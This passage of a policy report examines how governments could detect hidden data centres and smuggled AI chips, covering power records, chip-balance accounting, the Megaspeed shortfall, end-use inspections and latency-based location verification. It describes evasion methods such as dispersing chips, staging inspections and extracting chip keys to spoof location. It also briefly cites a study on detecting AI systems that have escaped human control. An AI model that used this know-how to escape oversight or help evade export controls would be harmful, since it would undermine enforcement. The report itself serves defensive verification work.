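The ratings above fall sharply when an owner tries to avoid detection. In that case, Koopmanschap and Barten rate satellites, aircraft and electricity records as only partly effective at 100,000 H100e and ineffective at 10,000. They say a site with 100,000 H100e would be difficult to conceal, but they list concealment among the subjects they investigated least.

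Wasil and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, consider infrared images particularly promising because a hidden data centre still produces heat. But factories and power plants produce heat too, so a warm building is only a candidate for inspection. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, also link images to inspections. They expect neither method to work well against well-hidden sites with strong security.

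Estimates of how much computing power a government could hide rest largely on judgement. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote Plan A, considered a competent Chinese effort that began a year before an agreement. The group estimated that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. A reader quotes this range in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, along with a central estimate of 1.5 million H100e, enough to fill 15 sites of 100,000 H100e each. The group says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that more work could substantially improve the analysis.

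Small or hidden data centres are a concern mainly for a treaty. A Chinese company with smuggled chips has little need to disguise its building, because data centres are lawful in China and images do not show which chips they hold.

### Spreading chips over many small sites

Spreading chips across many sites can defeat a search even if no single building is unusual. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, enough to fill 66 sites of 10,000 H100e or 660 sites of 1,000. The 90% interval for that estimate corresponds to 29 to 160 of the larger sites, or 290 to 1,600 of the smaller ones.

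Suppose investigators have a 90% chance of finding each of the 66 larger sites, and that each search succeeds or fails independently. They would find about 59 on average, but their chance of finding all 66 would be only about one in 1,000. With 660 smaller sites and a 10% chance of finding each, they would be almost certain to find at least one, but would miss about 594 on average.

Whether this counts as success depends on the purpose of the search. An export investigator who finds one site can trace serial numbers back to the seller, which may expose the smuggler's other customers, but a treaty inspector has to worry about the sites that remain. If those 594 sites each held 1,000 H100e, together they would have more than half the capacity of Colossus 2.

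Dispersal also burdens the owner, because each site needs a building, a power connection and people to replace failed equipment. Six hundred sites with five staff each would require 3,000 people, any of whom might reveal the operation.

### Whether small sites matter

A data centre small enough to escape detection may also be too small to worry about. At the efficiency assumed earlier, even 10,000 H100s would need about four years for a training run of Grok 4's size, and the model would be badly out of date by then. This is a good argument against searching every hotel-sized building for a secret frontier training run, but it is weaker if the owner can connect the sites. *Import AI 398* (Clark, 2025) points out that training across several data centres undermines policies of monitoring only the largest ones.

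The Plan A forecasters make a related argument about the total amount of hidden computing power. They calculated that a country with about 1.5% of the world's AI computing power would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, according to Astral Codex Ten, whose author wrote some of the plan. The estimate assumes that the agreement also slows everyone else's research, so it does not apply to export controls today.

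Many harmful uses require only a finished model, which a couple of servers can run. An expert interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect AI systems that have escaped human control, puts the minimum for running a model at eight to 16 chips, but says some designs need 72 or more. A site with 1,000 chips could still run 13 copies of a model that needs 72.

In *Andrew Lohn Testimony* (2026), Lohn told a US congressional commission that leading models were starting to give a tactical advantage in cybersecurity. He said an AI system from the company XBow had found more software vulnerabilities than any human on a leading public ranking.

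*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, finds that China's armed forces were also acquiring advanced US chips, along with models trained on US chips or distilled from US models. It draws on thousands of AI procurement documents that the armed forces published over three years. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) refers to a separate investigation by Mishel Kondi into the data centres behind surveillance in China's Uyghur region.

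The operator of a small site also needs a good model. Some are freely available, but developers usually keep the strongest ones on their own servers. *Signals in the Noise* therefore treats the few companies that provide frontier models as a point of control, and Lohn warns that China has growing reasons to steal the models themselves. If a government wants to prevent military use, protecting models may achieve more than using satellites to search for smaller sites, but it would not stop an army from using a model that anyone can download.

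### What electricity records add

A utility can notice a data centre that looks ordinary from above. Most commercial buildings use less electricity at night, whereas a data centre draws a high, fairly steady load at all hours. A building that looks like a small warehouse but draws 10 MW day and night warrants investigation.

Many facilities other than AI data centres have steady demand, though. Koopmanschap and Barten cite 137 US cryptocurrency-mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW. Smelters, chip factories and paper mills also run continuously. At 1 MW the candidates include hospitals, cold stores and telephone exchanges, and at 0.1 MW there are millions of similar customers in the United States alone. Checking for steady demand and examining images work better together, because images can rule out many of these sites. A smelter, for example, doesn't look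 like a warehouse.

More frequent power measurements might distinguish AI training from other loads. During training, chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results, and they use less power during the exchange. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) uses a model, taken from Ko and Zhu, in which power falls by about 30% roughly once a second. A monthly bill cannot show this pattern, so a meter at the site's power connection would have to take several readings a second.

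The paper tested its method only on synthetic data. Measurements of real training runs with an external meter are planned, but the hardware and experimental setup were not yet available. Published measurements support the model of training, though Ko and Zhu could not test it quantitatively because measurements from whole data centres are proprietary. The paper's own model of inference (running finished models) has weaker support because it had not been checked against measured power use. The method could therefore perform worse at a real site, where several customers may be training and running models at once. It also works only if someone has already chosen the site and installed the meter.

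Getting electricity records requires cooperation from the utility, and in an adversary's country that usually means cooperation from its government. Utilities also have no complete record of sites that generate their own power. Scher and Thiergart propose monitoring such generation as well as the public grid, but they think a state could produce substantial power covertly.

### Underground sensing, insiders and suppliers

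Underground sites are the hardest to find by satellite because there may be no building to photograph. Ground-vibration sensors can detect construction or machinery below the surface. Koopmanschap and Barten regard this as a way to confirm a suspicion, because the sensors have to be near the site. Scher and Thiergart add that such methods may not distinguish a data centre from other underground construction. An inspector with permission or an intelligence agency working secretly would have to place the sensors, and neither could cover a whole country.

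Insiders can reveal who owns the chips and what the chips are being used for, which no sensor can. Builders, electricians, technicians and researchers all know something about a site. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up this kind of human intelligence, including interviews by international officials, in less than a year. Wasil and colleagues call for whistleblower protections designed for the AI industry.

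Formal whistleblower protections may do little for a technician whose own government runs the hidden site, and a safe way to leave the country could matter more. Insider reports can also be mistaken or malicious, so they work best as a reason to check a particular building. Small sites have fewer employees and leave fewer public traces, although a large network of them involves more people who might report it.

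Baker and colleagues point out that data centres need many specialised components besides AI chips, and that the suppliers' public statements or private records could also reveal a hidden site. The maker of a 10 MW cooling plant, for example, knows where its engineers installed it. If that address isn't on any list of declared data centres, inspectors could investigate it. To see private records, they would need the supplier's consent or a legal right of access, and a foreign supplier may refuse.

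Supplier records become less useful as sites shrink. A chiller for 1,000 H100e is a standard product that distributors also sell to hotels, so the delivery address alone would arouse little suspicion. It might justify a visit if combined with an insider's report or a chip seller's delivery record, but different agencies and companies usually hold these pieces of information. CNAS proposes that the US Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies work together to locate smuggled chips, then share leads with BIS and the companies concerned.

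## Comparing the chips delivered with the chips installed

A seller knows how many chips it delivered, and an inspector can count how many are at the buyer's sites. The chip balance compares the two: chips delivered, minus chips found installed, minus chips lawfully moved on. The remainder is unaccounted for. For example, a hypothetical cloud company in Malaysia might have this balance after a year of buying B200s:

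| Entry | Evidence | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered | Seller's ledger | 20,000 |
| Found installed | Inspectors' count | 16,400 |
| Lawfully moved on | Export permits, repair receipts | 1,600 |
| Unaccounted for | | 2,000 |

The company then takes the inspectors to a warehouse, where 1,200 chips are still in crates because a data hall is behind schedule. Another 500 arrived after the inspectors' count but before the ledger's closing date, and the company can show the inspectors these too. That leaves 300 chips unaccounted for. If the ledger lists serial numbers, the inspectors know which 300 to look for.

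Every entry can be wrong. The ledger may omit chips the company bought second-hand. The installed count may include fakes, like the replica servers in the alleged Supermicro scheme. The buyer usually supplies the evidence for chips it no longer has, so a smuggler has a reason to forge it.

### What nuclear accounting teaches about shortfalls

The chip balance follows the example of nuclear material accounting. Non-proliferation treaties require most states to declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is. Inspectors regularly check those declarations by measuring the material, comparing each plant's layout with its plans and keeping the site under surveillance. Baker found no known major failure in the strongest widely used version of this system, although that version had faced few known attempts at serious violations.

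The operator of a nuclear plant adds its receipts to its opening stock, then subtracts shipments and closing stock. The result is rarely zero, even when nothing has been taken. Much of the material is liquid, powder or scrap, some of it sticks to the pipes, and every measurement has an error. If a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and can measure the total to within 1%, the error could be as large as 80 kg. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses 8 kg as the approximate amount needed for one bomb. A shortfall of several bombs' worth could therefore be a measurement error, and the theft of 8 kg might not change the balance noticeably. Inspectors compare any shortfall with the expected error, and use seals and cameras to detect removals too small to show up in the balance.

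Chips are easy to count because they come in whole units with serial numbers. A complete inventory should have almost no measurement error, so a shortfall of 300 means 300 specific chips are somewhere else. The count is less accurate when analysts have to estimate it from the chips' price or a building's power supply.

In other ways chips are harder to track than plutonium. Their owners have no treaty obligation to declare them, and companies routinely and lawfully resell, repair and scrap them. Instruments can recognise plutonium by its radiation, whereas a replica server may look real until somebody tries to use it. Even if the number of chips installed matches the number delivered, a restricted customer could be using them remotely.

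Baker outlines how inspectors could verify chip accounts under a treaty. He roughly estimates that the direct cost of inspections would be no more than states already accept for nuclear non-proliferation, provided the rules cover only computing-intensive AI development in data centres.

### Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips

The largest publicly reported shortfall involves Megaspeed International, a Singaporean cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips in Malaysia and Indonesia to customers including Alibaba. Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed* (2025) summarises a Bloomberg investigation into the company. Megaspeed began as a subsidiary of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company, which sold it in 2023. A shell company owned by Tan Yong Pong, now Megaspeed's chief executive, bought it that November. Four days later, Megaspeed became an official Nvidia cloud partner. It ended the year with $5.7 million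 in cash.

By November 2025 Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, about 800 times that sum, without explaining how it paid. Some of the money came from Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions. According to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), Apex lent money to Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, which pledged its entire business as collateral.

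Bloomberg estimated the imports from Malaysian and Indonesian customs data at 136,000 chips or more, over half of them from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. Nvidia had catalogued servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites, according to the passage Epoch AI quotes. The difference is about 50,000 chips, or 37% of the imports.

A gap that large is unlikely to be a clerical error, but it could have several innocent causes. Some chips may have been in storage, or at sites that Nvidia hadn't visited. A server that moved from Malaysia to Indonesia would appear in both countries' import records. Chips could also have arrived after Nvidia's count, since the import figures run to November 2025.

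The estimate of deliveries also depends on the price analysts assume per chip. Bloomberg's figures imply an average of about $33,800. An analyst who had only the $4.6 billion total and assumed $50,000 per chip would conclude that Megaspeed had imported 92,000 chips, and the shortfall would be only 6,000.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It said in a statement on 23 December 2025 that BIS, Nvidia and Malaysia's trade ministry had inspected its sites and found no evidence of illicit transfers (The Business Times, *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed’s unit*). The ministry has since said that Speedmatrix "has never been cleared" of wrongdoing (The Korea Times, *Malaysia probes Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion*, 2026).

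Nvidia said it had found no evidence of diversion. According to Thairath Online, it also said that all the chips were accounted for on site. That is hard to reconcile with the count of 86,000, unless Nvidia meant only the chips it expected to find at the sites it visited. Bloomberg found no clear evidence that chips had gone to China, so when Epoch AI estimated total smuggling, it assumed that anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 had been diverted there.

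### From the first inquiry to the blacklist

In a joint statement quoted by NPR, the Commerce and Justice Departments said that Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 after its own monitoring for chip diversion identified suspicious activity. MeriTalk reports that Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and that in June its agents carried out an on-site check with Singaporean officials and interviewed Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive. It also reports that Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list that month and that the Justice Department later took the lead in the criminal investigation.

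Nvidia's decision may not have stopped all deliveries, because server makers also sell its chips. Trade records show that Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary imported Nvidia hardware between 2024 and 2026 from suppliers including a unit of the Taiwanese company Gigabyte, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*.

The US government did not blacklist Megaspeed until 23 November 2026, 17 months after the on-site check. By then the company was at the centre of a scandal over Alice Huang's relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. US officials suspect her of spying for China, which calls the accusation groundless. The listing covers Megaspeed, Apex, Speedmatrix and four other companies. They now need a licence for any item subject to US export rules, and BIS will normally refuse it.

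The companies were officially listed because of a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion. The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist* notes that the document named neither the chips nor their intended recipients. A listing based on risk does not establish that any of the 50,000 chips reached China. Alibaba says that Apex has never diverted restricted chips and that adding it to the list was a mistake.

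The listing's reach is also disputed. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, points out that it lacks the usual footnote extending such bans to foreign-made goods that contain US technology. BIS replies that any export of advanced AI chips to Megaspeed is now unlawful, wherever the chips are made, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*.

Megaspeed's original purchases may have been lawful, since Reuters notes that Singaporean companies then needed no US licence for them. What happened afterwards is unproven. The joint statement included a promise to act against "any criminal conduct that may have occurred". Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said there was no evidence that Megaspeed's hardware had left the country, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. But Malaysia began requiring a permit to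 export such chips only in July 2025, so earlier shipments could have left without one.

Bloomberg reported more direct evidence on 27 November. Chinese documents listed the serial numbers of a system with 72 Blackwell chips at a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. Gigabyte traced them to a shipment it made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. The company would not name the customer or say whether it had sold to Megaspeed, so the system cannot yet be counted among Megaspeed's missing chips. Even if it could, it would account for only about 0.14% of the shortfall. But matching serial numbers can show where a chip started and ended up, whereas the balance shows only that chips are missing.

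Megaspeed announced on 12 November that a US law firm would make a complete inventory of its chips. Tom's Hardware notes that Megaspeed did not disclose how many chips it owns or which models. To reconcile the chips installed with those delivered, the law firm would have to compare the serial numbers it finds with the sellers' records, because a total alone could include replicas or chips that Megaspeed had acquired elsewhere.

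### Converting power into chips

An analyst without access to the building can estimate the number of chips from its power supply. Epoch AI's method starts with the rated power of one chip, then adds the power of the rest of the server and other IT equipment. Nvidia rates the B200 at about 1.2 kW in its 72-chip rack. Multiplying by Epoch's combined overhead factor of 1.74 gives about 2.1 kW of IT power per chip.

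At that rate, 50,000 B200s would need 105 MW. Epoch thinks about 80% of Megaspeed's missing chips are B200s. If the rest are H100s, which need about 1.4 kW each, the total is:

- 40,000 B200s × 2.1 kW = 84 MW.
- 10,000 H100s × 1.4 kW = 14 MW.
- Total IT power = 98 MW.

The missing chips would fill a data centre large enough for Epoch's public list if they were all run together, but nothing suggests that one buyer has them all. If they went to 500 buyers in lots of 100, each buyer would need only about 0.2 MW, and satellite images would be of little use for finding them.

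The conversion also works in the other direction, from a known building to the chips it could hold, but the result is imprecise. A site with an estimated 100 MW of IT power could run about 47,600 B200s. Once the factor-of-1.4 error in the cooling estimate is included, the range is much wider:

| True IT power | B200s it could run |
|---|---|
| 71 MW | 34,000 |
| 100 MW | 47,600 |
| 140 MW | 67,000 |

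Suppose the buyer received 60,000 B200s. About 12,400 of them wouldn't fit under the central estimate, but the building may have room for all 60,000. A smuggler could also receive 47,000 chips and send 13,000 to China, and the remaining 34,000 would still fall within the range.

The Megaspeed gap is, in principle, larger than this error. If Megaspeed's chips were all of one kind, 136,000 would need 58% more power than 86,000. But Megaspeed rents space in other companies' buildings, and the cooling equipment outside may serve several tenants, so an image of a building can't show how much of its power Megaspeed uses.

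*Bain Capital's data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (Free Malaysia Today, 2026) reports that the operator Bridge Data Centres told its lenders in a February 2026 letter that it had given another company, Zenlayer, 68.4 MW of Malaysian capacity earmarked for Megaspeed. If the figure refers to IT power, that space could have held about 32,600 B200s, nearly two-thirds of the missing chips. Some of the missing chips may therefore have been in storage, waiting for space there. After the change of tenant, Megaspeed would have needed another site for them, but overhead images of the building would not have shown the change.

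Megaspeed also planned a data centre of its own in Johor. Its subsidiary MSFusion fell behind on payments for the land in August 2026 but had settled the debt by 9 September, according to The Business Times. A data centre still being planned might explain why a company has bought chips early, but not where the chips are.

### The same power with different chips

Even an exact power figure would not identify the chips. Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100e of computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). Epoch thinks it runs on Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C chips. The same power could support much more computing with Nvidia hardware:

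| Chips using 170 MW | Number of chips | Computing capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | Depends on the mixture | 81,000 H100e |
| Nvidia H100 | About 120,000 | 120,000 H100e |
| Nvidia B200 | About 81,000 | 186,000 H100e |

The B200 figure is 2.3 times Epoch's estimate for the actual site. Part of the difference may come from empty racks, because Epoch assumes that about 76% of the racks are in use. If the 170 MW includes power for the empty racks, B200s at the same occupancy would give about 141,000 H100e, which is still 1.7 times Epoch's estimate.

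Power can be a misleading measure of computing capacity. In a November 2026 report, Epoch AI estimated Horinger's computing capacity at 7% of Colossus 2's, but Horinger has about 18% as much IT power. An observer who compared the two sites by their cooling equipment alone would overestimate Horinger's computing capacity by a factor of about two and a half.

Computing capacity per megawatt can also change within one campus. Epoch expects Horinger's next building, planned for early 2028, to use Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips. It would add 135 MW but only 37,000 H100e, or about 270 H100e per megawatt, compared with about 480 at the site today. Applying today's ratio to the new building would overstate its computing capacity by about 75%.

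A 170 MW site with Huawei chips breaks no US rule on exporting Nvidia hardware, but if it instead held 81,000 unlicensed B200s, it would be the biggest smuggling case yet made public. Epoch bases its view of Horinger's chips on evidence other than power, including the owner's identity, company disclosures and the chips available to Huawei. That evidence gives good reason to expect Ascend chips there, but it would not reveal a hall secretly filled with Nvidia servers.

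### A ledger for the whole world

The same comparison is possible for all the AI chips ever sold, with much larger errors. In the Epoch figures used earlier to count smaller buyers, named companies own 78% of 20.2 million chips, and 3.36 million belong to other owners outside China. Five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of total AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. That share is not directly comparable with the 78%, which is a share of the number of chips.

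Epoch AI doesn't assign the 3.36 million chips to particular companies, but they aren't missing in the way that Megaspeed's 50,000 are. Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists the main owners as smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects outside the United States, firms that run their own models, and scientific laboratories. CoreWeave, one of these cloud companies, has 850 MW of active capacity, enough for roughly 400,000 B200s. Government-backed projects made up about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but most of these projects seem to belong to companies, so the groups overlap.

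The 3.36 million chips in the "other" category, whose owners are unnamed, could easily include smuggled chips. If a Malaysian cloud company buys 1,000 chips and secretly sends them to China, a ledger based on sales still lists them as the Malaysian company's. Epoch's estimate of 466,000 chips smuggled by the end of 2025 equals about 14% of the category. That estimate is based on separate evidence, so the size of the category neither supports nor contradicts it.

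Errors in the total could also hide smuggling on that scale. Most estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* have a 90% interval that extends by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Even a 10% error in the world total would be 2 million chips, four times Epoch's central estimate of smuggling. The sales figures also include chips that have since failed or gone out of use.

Timing is another source of error. Nvidia and other vendors record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that the finished server may reach its owner later and installation can take weeks or months more. At any moment, many lawfully sold chips are therefore in factories, lorries and unfinished data halls.

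The ledger also doesn't record where chips are. It lists them under the company that owns them, regardless of which country they are in or who rents them. An analyst could try to fill this gap by subtracting the chips at known data centres from the world total, but Epoch's list of sites probably covers less than half of the world's AI computing power. Although a world ledger can't identify a smuggler, it is useful for judging whether an estimate of smuggling is plausible and as a starting inventory for a treaty.

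### Malaysia's plan to collect both sides of the balance

Malaysia wants data centres to supply some of the missing information. On 12 November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said a planned law would require them to disclose their electricity use and the number of GPUs they import. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) adds that the government wants to know who operates each site and where it is. Malaysia has approved 117 data-centre projects, and 55 are operating.

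The requirement is not yet law. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026), which covers the same announcement, reports only that the government is considering a law. According to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*, Malaysia's digital ministry is drafting a data-centre bill and expects to present it to Parliament in 2027 if the government approves. The trade ministry is gathering information about customers, including those in China.

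Malaysian law covers only part of the problem. A company needs no permit to import AI chips, but since July 2025 it has needed one to export high-performance US chips or move them through the country. False customs declarations are also an offence, but Johari said the digital ministry was still reviewing whether current laws could be used against re-exports of US-restricted chips. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that the government admits it has no specific law to stop physical re-exports, which is hard to reconcile with the permit requirement.

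The proposed figures would make a large fraud easier to detect than a small one. Suppose a tenant declares 40,000 B200s. They could draw 84 MW of IT power at full load, or 50 to 67 MW at the usual 60 to 80% of capacity. If the meter shows 50 MW, the tenant may be running all 40,000 chips at 60% of capacity, or may have exported 10,000 and be running the other 30,000 at 80%. A reading of 10 MW would be much harder to explain, unless most of the servers had not yet been installed.

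Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* makes a similar objection and argues that reliable checks need physical inventories or a way to track individual processors. Johari did not say whether companies would have to disclose chip models and serial numbers, or whether officials would inspect the sites. Officials need the model to work out how much power a given number of chips should use, and the serial numbers to tell whether the chips in the building are the ones the company imported.

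Johari has since said that the rule will cover only GPUs subject to US export controls. A tenant could therefore hide a shortfall from a power meter. For example, it could export 10,000 B200s and use the 21 MW this frees up to run Huawei chips, which it doesn't have to declare, so total power use would barely change.

The rule's drafters also need to consider tenants. If only data centre operators had to report, the rule could miss the companies whose reports the government needs most. Speedmatrix, for example, rents space in other companies' data centres, so the operators of those buildings may not have imported the chips or know who uses them. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told The Straits Times that operators of shared buildings may have limited knowledge of the final users, and that confidentiality agreements bind most of them.

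Another proposal would make operators pay for all the electricity capacity they reserve, even if they use only half of it. A tenant that reserved 84 MW to make an order for 40,000 B200s look credible would then be expensive to host if most of the chips went elsewhere.

Malaysia also needs independent delivery figures to compare with what data centres declare. On 30 November Johari urged Nvidia to identify its Malaysian buyers and share its background checks on them, according to The Rakyat Post. Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to pause shipments of AI servers to Malaysia and three neighbouring countries. A pause would make a first inventory easier because fewer chips would arrive during the count.

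## Confirming where the chips are and who uses them

When a chip balance leaves chips unaccounted for, officials can visit the buyer's site to look for them, and software can estimate remotely where they are running. Neither method shows who is renting the chips' computing power, so a site can pass every physical check and still serve a restricted customer.

### How an end-use check works

BIS makes some end-use checks before it grants a licence, to see whether the buyer is genuine and has room for the goods. It makes others after delivery, to see whether the goods arrived and are still there. A gap in the chip balance, a licence condition or a tip can justify visiting a buyer after delivery. It also makes sense to pick some sites at random, because a smuggler who knows the criteria can arrange his paperwork to avoid meeting them.

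BIS then needs the host government's consent, since US officials have no right to enter a warehouse in Malaysia or Thailand. Under an October 2022 policy, if the host stalls and 60 days pass without a check, BIS can put the buyer on its Unverified List, which makes US goods harder to buy. After another 60 days, it can start moving the buyer to the Entity List, the US trade blacklist. But consent takes time, and a buyer who hears of the visit in advance can borrow servers or build fakes.

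On site, the inspectors count the servers and compare serial numbers with the seller's ledger. A large site has too many servers to open them all, so they check a sample. If a buyer claims 2,000 servers but 100 are missing or fake, inspectors who ask to see 50 machines picked at random from the ledger have about a 92% chance of hitting at least one of the 100. If only 20 are missing, the chance falls to 40%, and they would need to check about 280 servers to raise it to 95%. These odds hold only if the inspectors choose the sample, because a host who chooses it can leave out every missing machine.

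A serial number on a sticker is weak evidence because the sticker can be removed with a hair dryer, as allegedly happened in the Supermicro scheme. It's better to switch the server on, read the number that the chip itself reports and have the chip run a short calculation, which a replica can't do.

The last step is a return visit, and few officials are available to make one. Grunewald and Aird counted only one officer for South-East Asia in 2023. At one visit a week, that officer would need more than a year to see each of Malaysia's 55 operating data centres, and would have no time for Singapore, Thailand or Indonesia.

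### What one visit cannot prove

Operation Gatekeeper is the US Justice Department's investigation of the Texas smuggling ring whose relabelled chips were shipped as "adapter modules". The case involves at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. At the server price used earlier, that would buy about 600 servers with 4,800 chips, which would need only 6 MW.

Inspections were part of the alleged scheme. Prosecutors say one defendant helped recruit people to inspect the mislabelled goods for a logistics company in Hong Kong, and agreed to tell them not to mention that the goods were going to China. A report from such an inspection would show that somebody had seen boxes in a warehouse, and it could look proper to a reader who didn't know who had hired the inspector.

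Even an honest inspector sees a site only on the day of the visit. In this case the goods passed through US warehouses on their way out, so an inspector who came before the relabelling could have found genuine chips with correct labels, and the chips could have been shipped out soon afterwards. If chips stay in a warehouse for three weeks and officials visit once a year on a random date, they have about a 6% chance of arriving while the chips are there.

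A dishonest buyer will find it harder to pass a later inspection at the address where the servers are supposed to run, because that requires keeping real machines there or borrowing them again. Unannounced visits are harder still to pass, but the host government must agree to them, and no realistic number of inspectors could watch a site between visits.

### Locating a chip by the delay of its replies

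Software can do some of that watching. The method, known as location verification, uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server measures how long the exchange took. The maximum distance is then:

- Maximum distance = (reply time − the chip's processing time) ÷ 2 × signal speed

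Signals in ordinary optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond (ms), two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. The table leaves out processing time.

| Reply time | Maximum distance through fibre | Maximum distance at the speed of light in a vacuum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 200 km | 300 km |
| 5 ms | 500 km | 750 km |
| 15 ms | 1,500 km | 2,250 km |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | 4,500 km |

Suppose the server is in Singapore and the chip is supposed to be across the strait in Johor. Hainan, the large island off China's south coast, is roughly 2,000 km away. A reply within 5 ms means that the chip can't be in Hainan, whatever its owner claims or its internet address suggests. A reply after 15 ms also rules out Hainan if the signal went through ordinary fibre, but a determined smuggler with a faster link could in theory send a reply from there in that time.

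Delay can only put an upper limit on distance. A reply after 30 ms could come from a chip in Hainan, but also from one in Johor on a congested network. Because congestion can slow a signal and nothing can speed it up, the server should repeat the measurement many times and keep the fastest reply.

The method usually identifies a region, or at best a country. Using a server in Singapore, it can't distinguish a data centre in Johor from one on a nearby Indonesian island, or confirm a street address. Confirming the country is harder when a border is near the server. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so a server there would need a reply within 1.4 ms to show that a chip was still in Vietnam, and the chip's own processing could easily take longer than that. More servers help because each one limits the chip's possible location to a circle on the map, and the chip has to be inside all of the circles.

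The weakest point is the secret key. If somebody extracts it from a chip, an ordinary computer in Johor can sign the replies while the chip itself runs in Shenzhen, and the timing will match a chip in Johor. Extracting a key from modern hardware is difficult, but a smuggler with thousands of chips has a reason to pay for it. The smuggler would also have to keep the real chip from answering, because simultaneous replies from different places with the same key would reveal the deception.

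A chip can also stop replying. This may have a lawful cause, since some data centres keep their machines off the internet for security, and chips fail. If 5% of chips failed in a year, a site with 40,000 would have 2,000 that no longer replied, enough to hide the loss of a few exported at a time. The owner would have to show inspectors the failed chips, so the software does not replace visits, but officials can use it to decide which sites to visit first.

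A tracker hidden in a shipment can show only where the shipment goes. Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had secretly placed trackers in some shipments of AI servers that they considered likely to be diverted. A tracker can reveal a crate's route through a transit country, which customs records often don't show. It stops being useful when its battery dies or somebody finds it, and it stays with the packaging if the smuggler repacks the servers. Investigators also have to suspect the shipment before it leaves.

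### Nvidia's tool and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia will require some AI data centres outside the United States to use software that verifies their chips' location and identity, according to The Korea Times. The company announced this shortly before Jensen Huang was due to appear in Congress. It will also hire three compliance and security officers who report to Huang.

Because the requirement doesn't cover every site, a smuggler can buy chips for a site outside it, or buy them second-hand from a site that has never had to install the tool. Nvidia also still judges its own customers. BIS would learn more if it received the raw measurements and a list of the chips that have stopped responding.

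A law could cover every seller. The Chip Security Act, a bill first introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to build location verification into advanced chips before shipping them abroad and to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that senators were still considering proposals on chip tracking in mid-November 2026. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

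Opponents of location verification have three main worries, one of which is security. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, and the company replied that its chips had no backdoors and should not have any. A hidden way to control a chip would be useful to hackers as well as governments. Supporters answer that location verification needs no such control, because the chip only has to sign a number and return it, without letting anyone read its data or switch it off. That answers the technical objection well if Nvidia lets customers examine the code, but it is less likely to reassure a customer who fears that a government will demand more once the software is in place.

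Privacy is a more practical concern. A record of every chip's replies would show how many chips a company has, when it installed them and where it is building. A competitor or a foreign military would want this information. The system could avoid revealing most of it by reporting only the country each chip is in, and only when that changes, but investigators would then learn less.

Host governments may object to a US-ordered monitoring system on their territory, even if they dislike smuggling. Singapore's government has said that it does not enforce US export controls. A host could run the local servers itself and pass on only the alerts. This might suit Malaysia, because its government wants to know what its data centres have imported. If hosts and customers refuse monitoring entirely, they may buy Huawei's chips instead, and the United States would know nothing about those chips.

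### When the chips are there but the customer is restricted

Location verification would not have detected the biggest change in how Chinese companies get US computing power, which is their remote use of chips in other countries. Every chip on record at a data centre in Johor can be in its rack and reply within 2 ms while a company in Beijing uses them all.

China makes extensive use of AI chips through remote access. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, citing Nikkei Asia, reports that the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, expects remote access to supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. S&P Global's figure of 65% for the Chinese share of Johor's data centre capacity is less direct evidence, because it covers capacity in general and doesn't show how much of the space contains controlled chips.

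Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025. If that was about a third of the country's computing power, the total was about 2 million H100e. If that total covers only chips inside China and has not grown since, rented chips would have to supply another 670,000 H100e to make up a quarter of the whole, about as much as all the smuggling. The total has surely grown, so the rented amount would be larger, but both inputs are uncertain and the two organisations may count differently.

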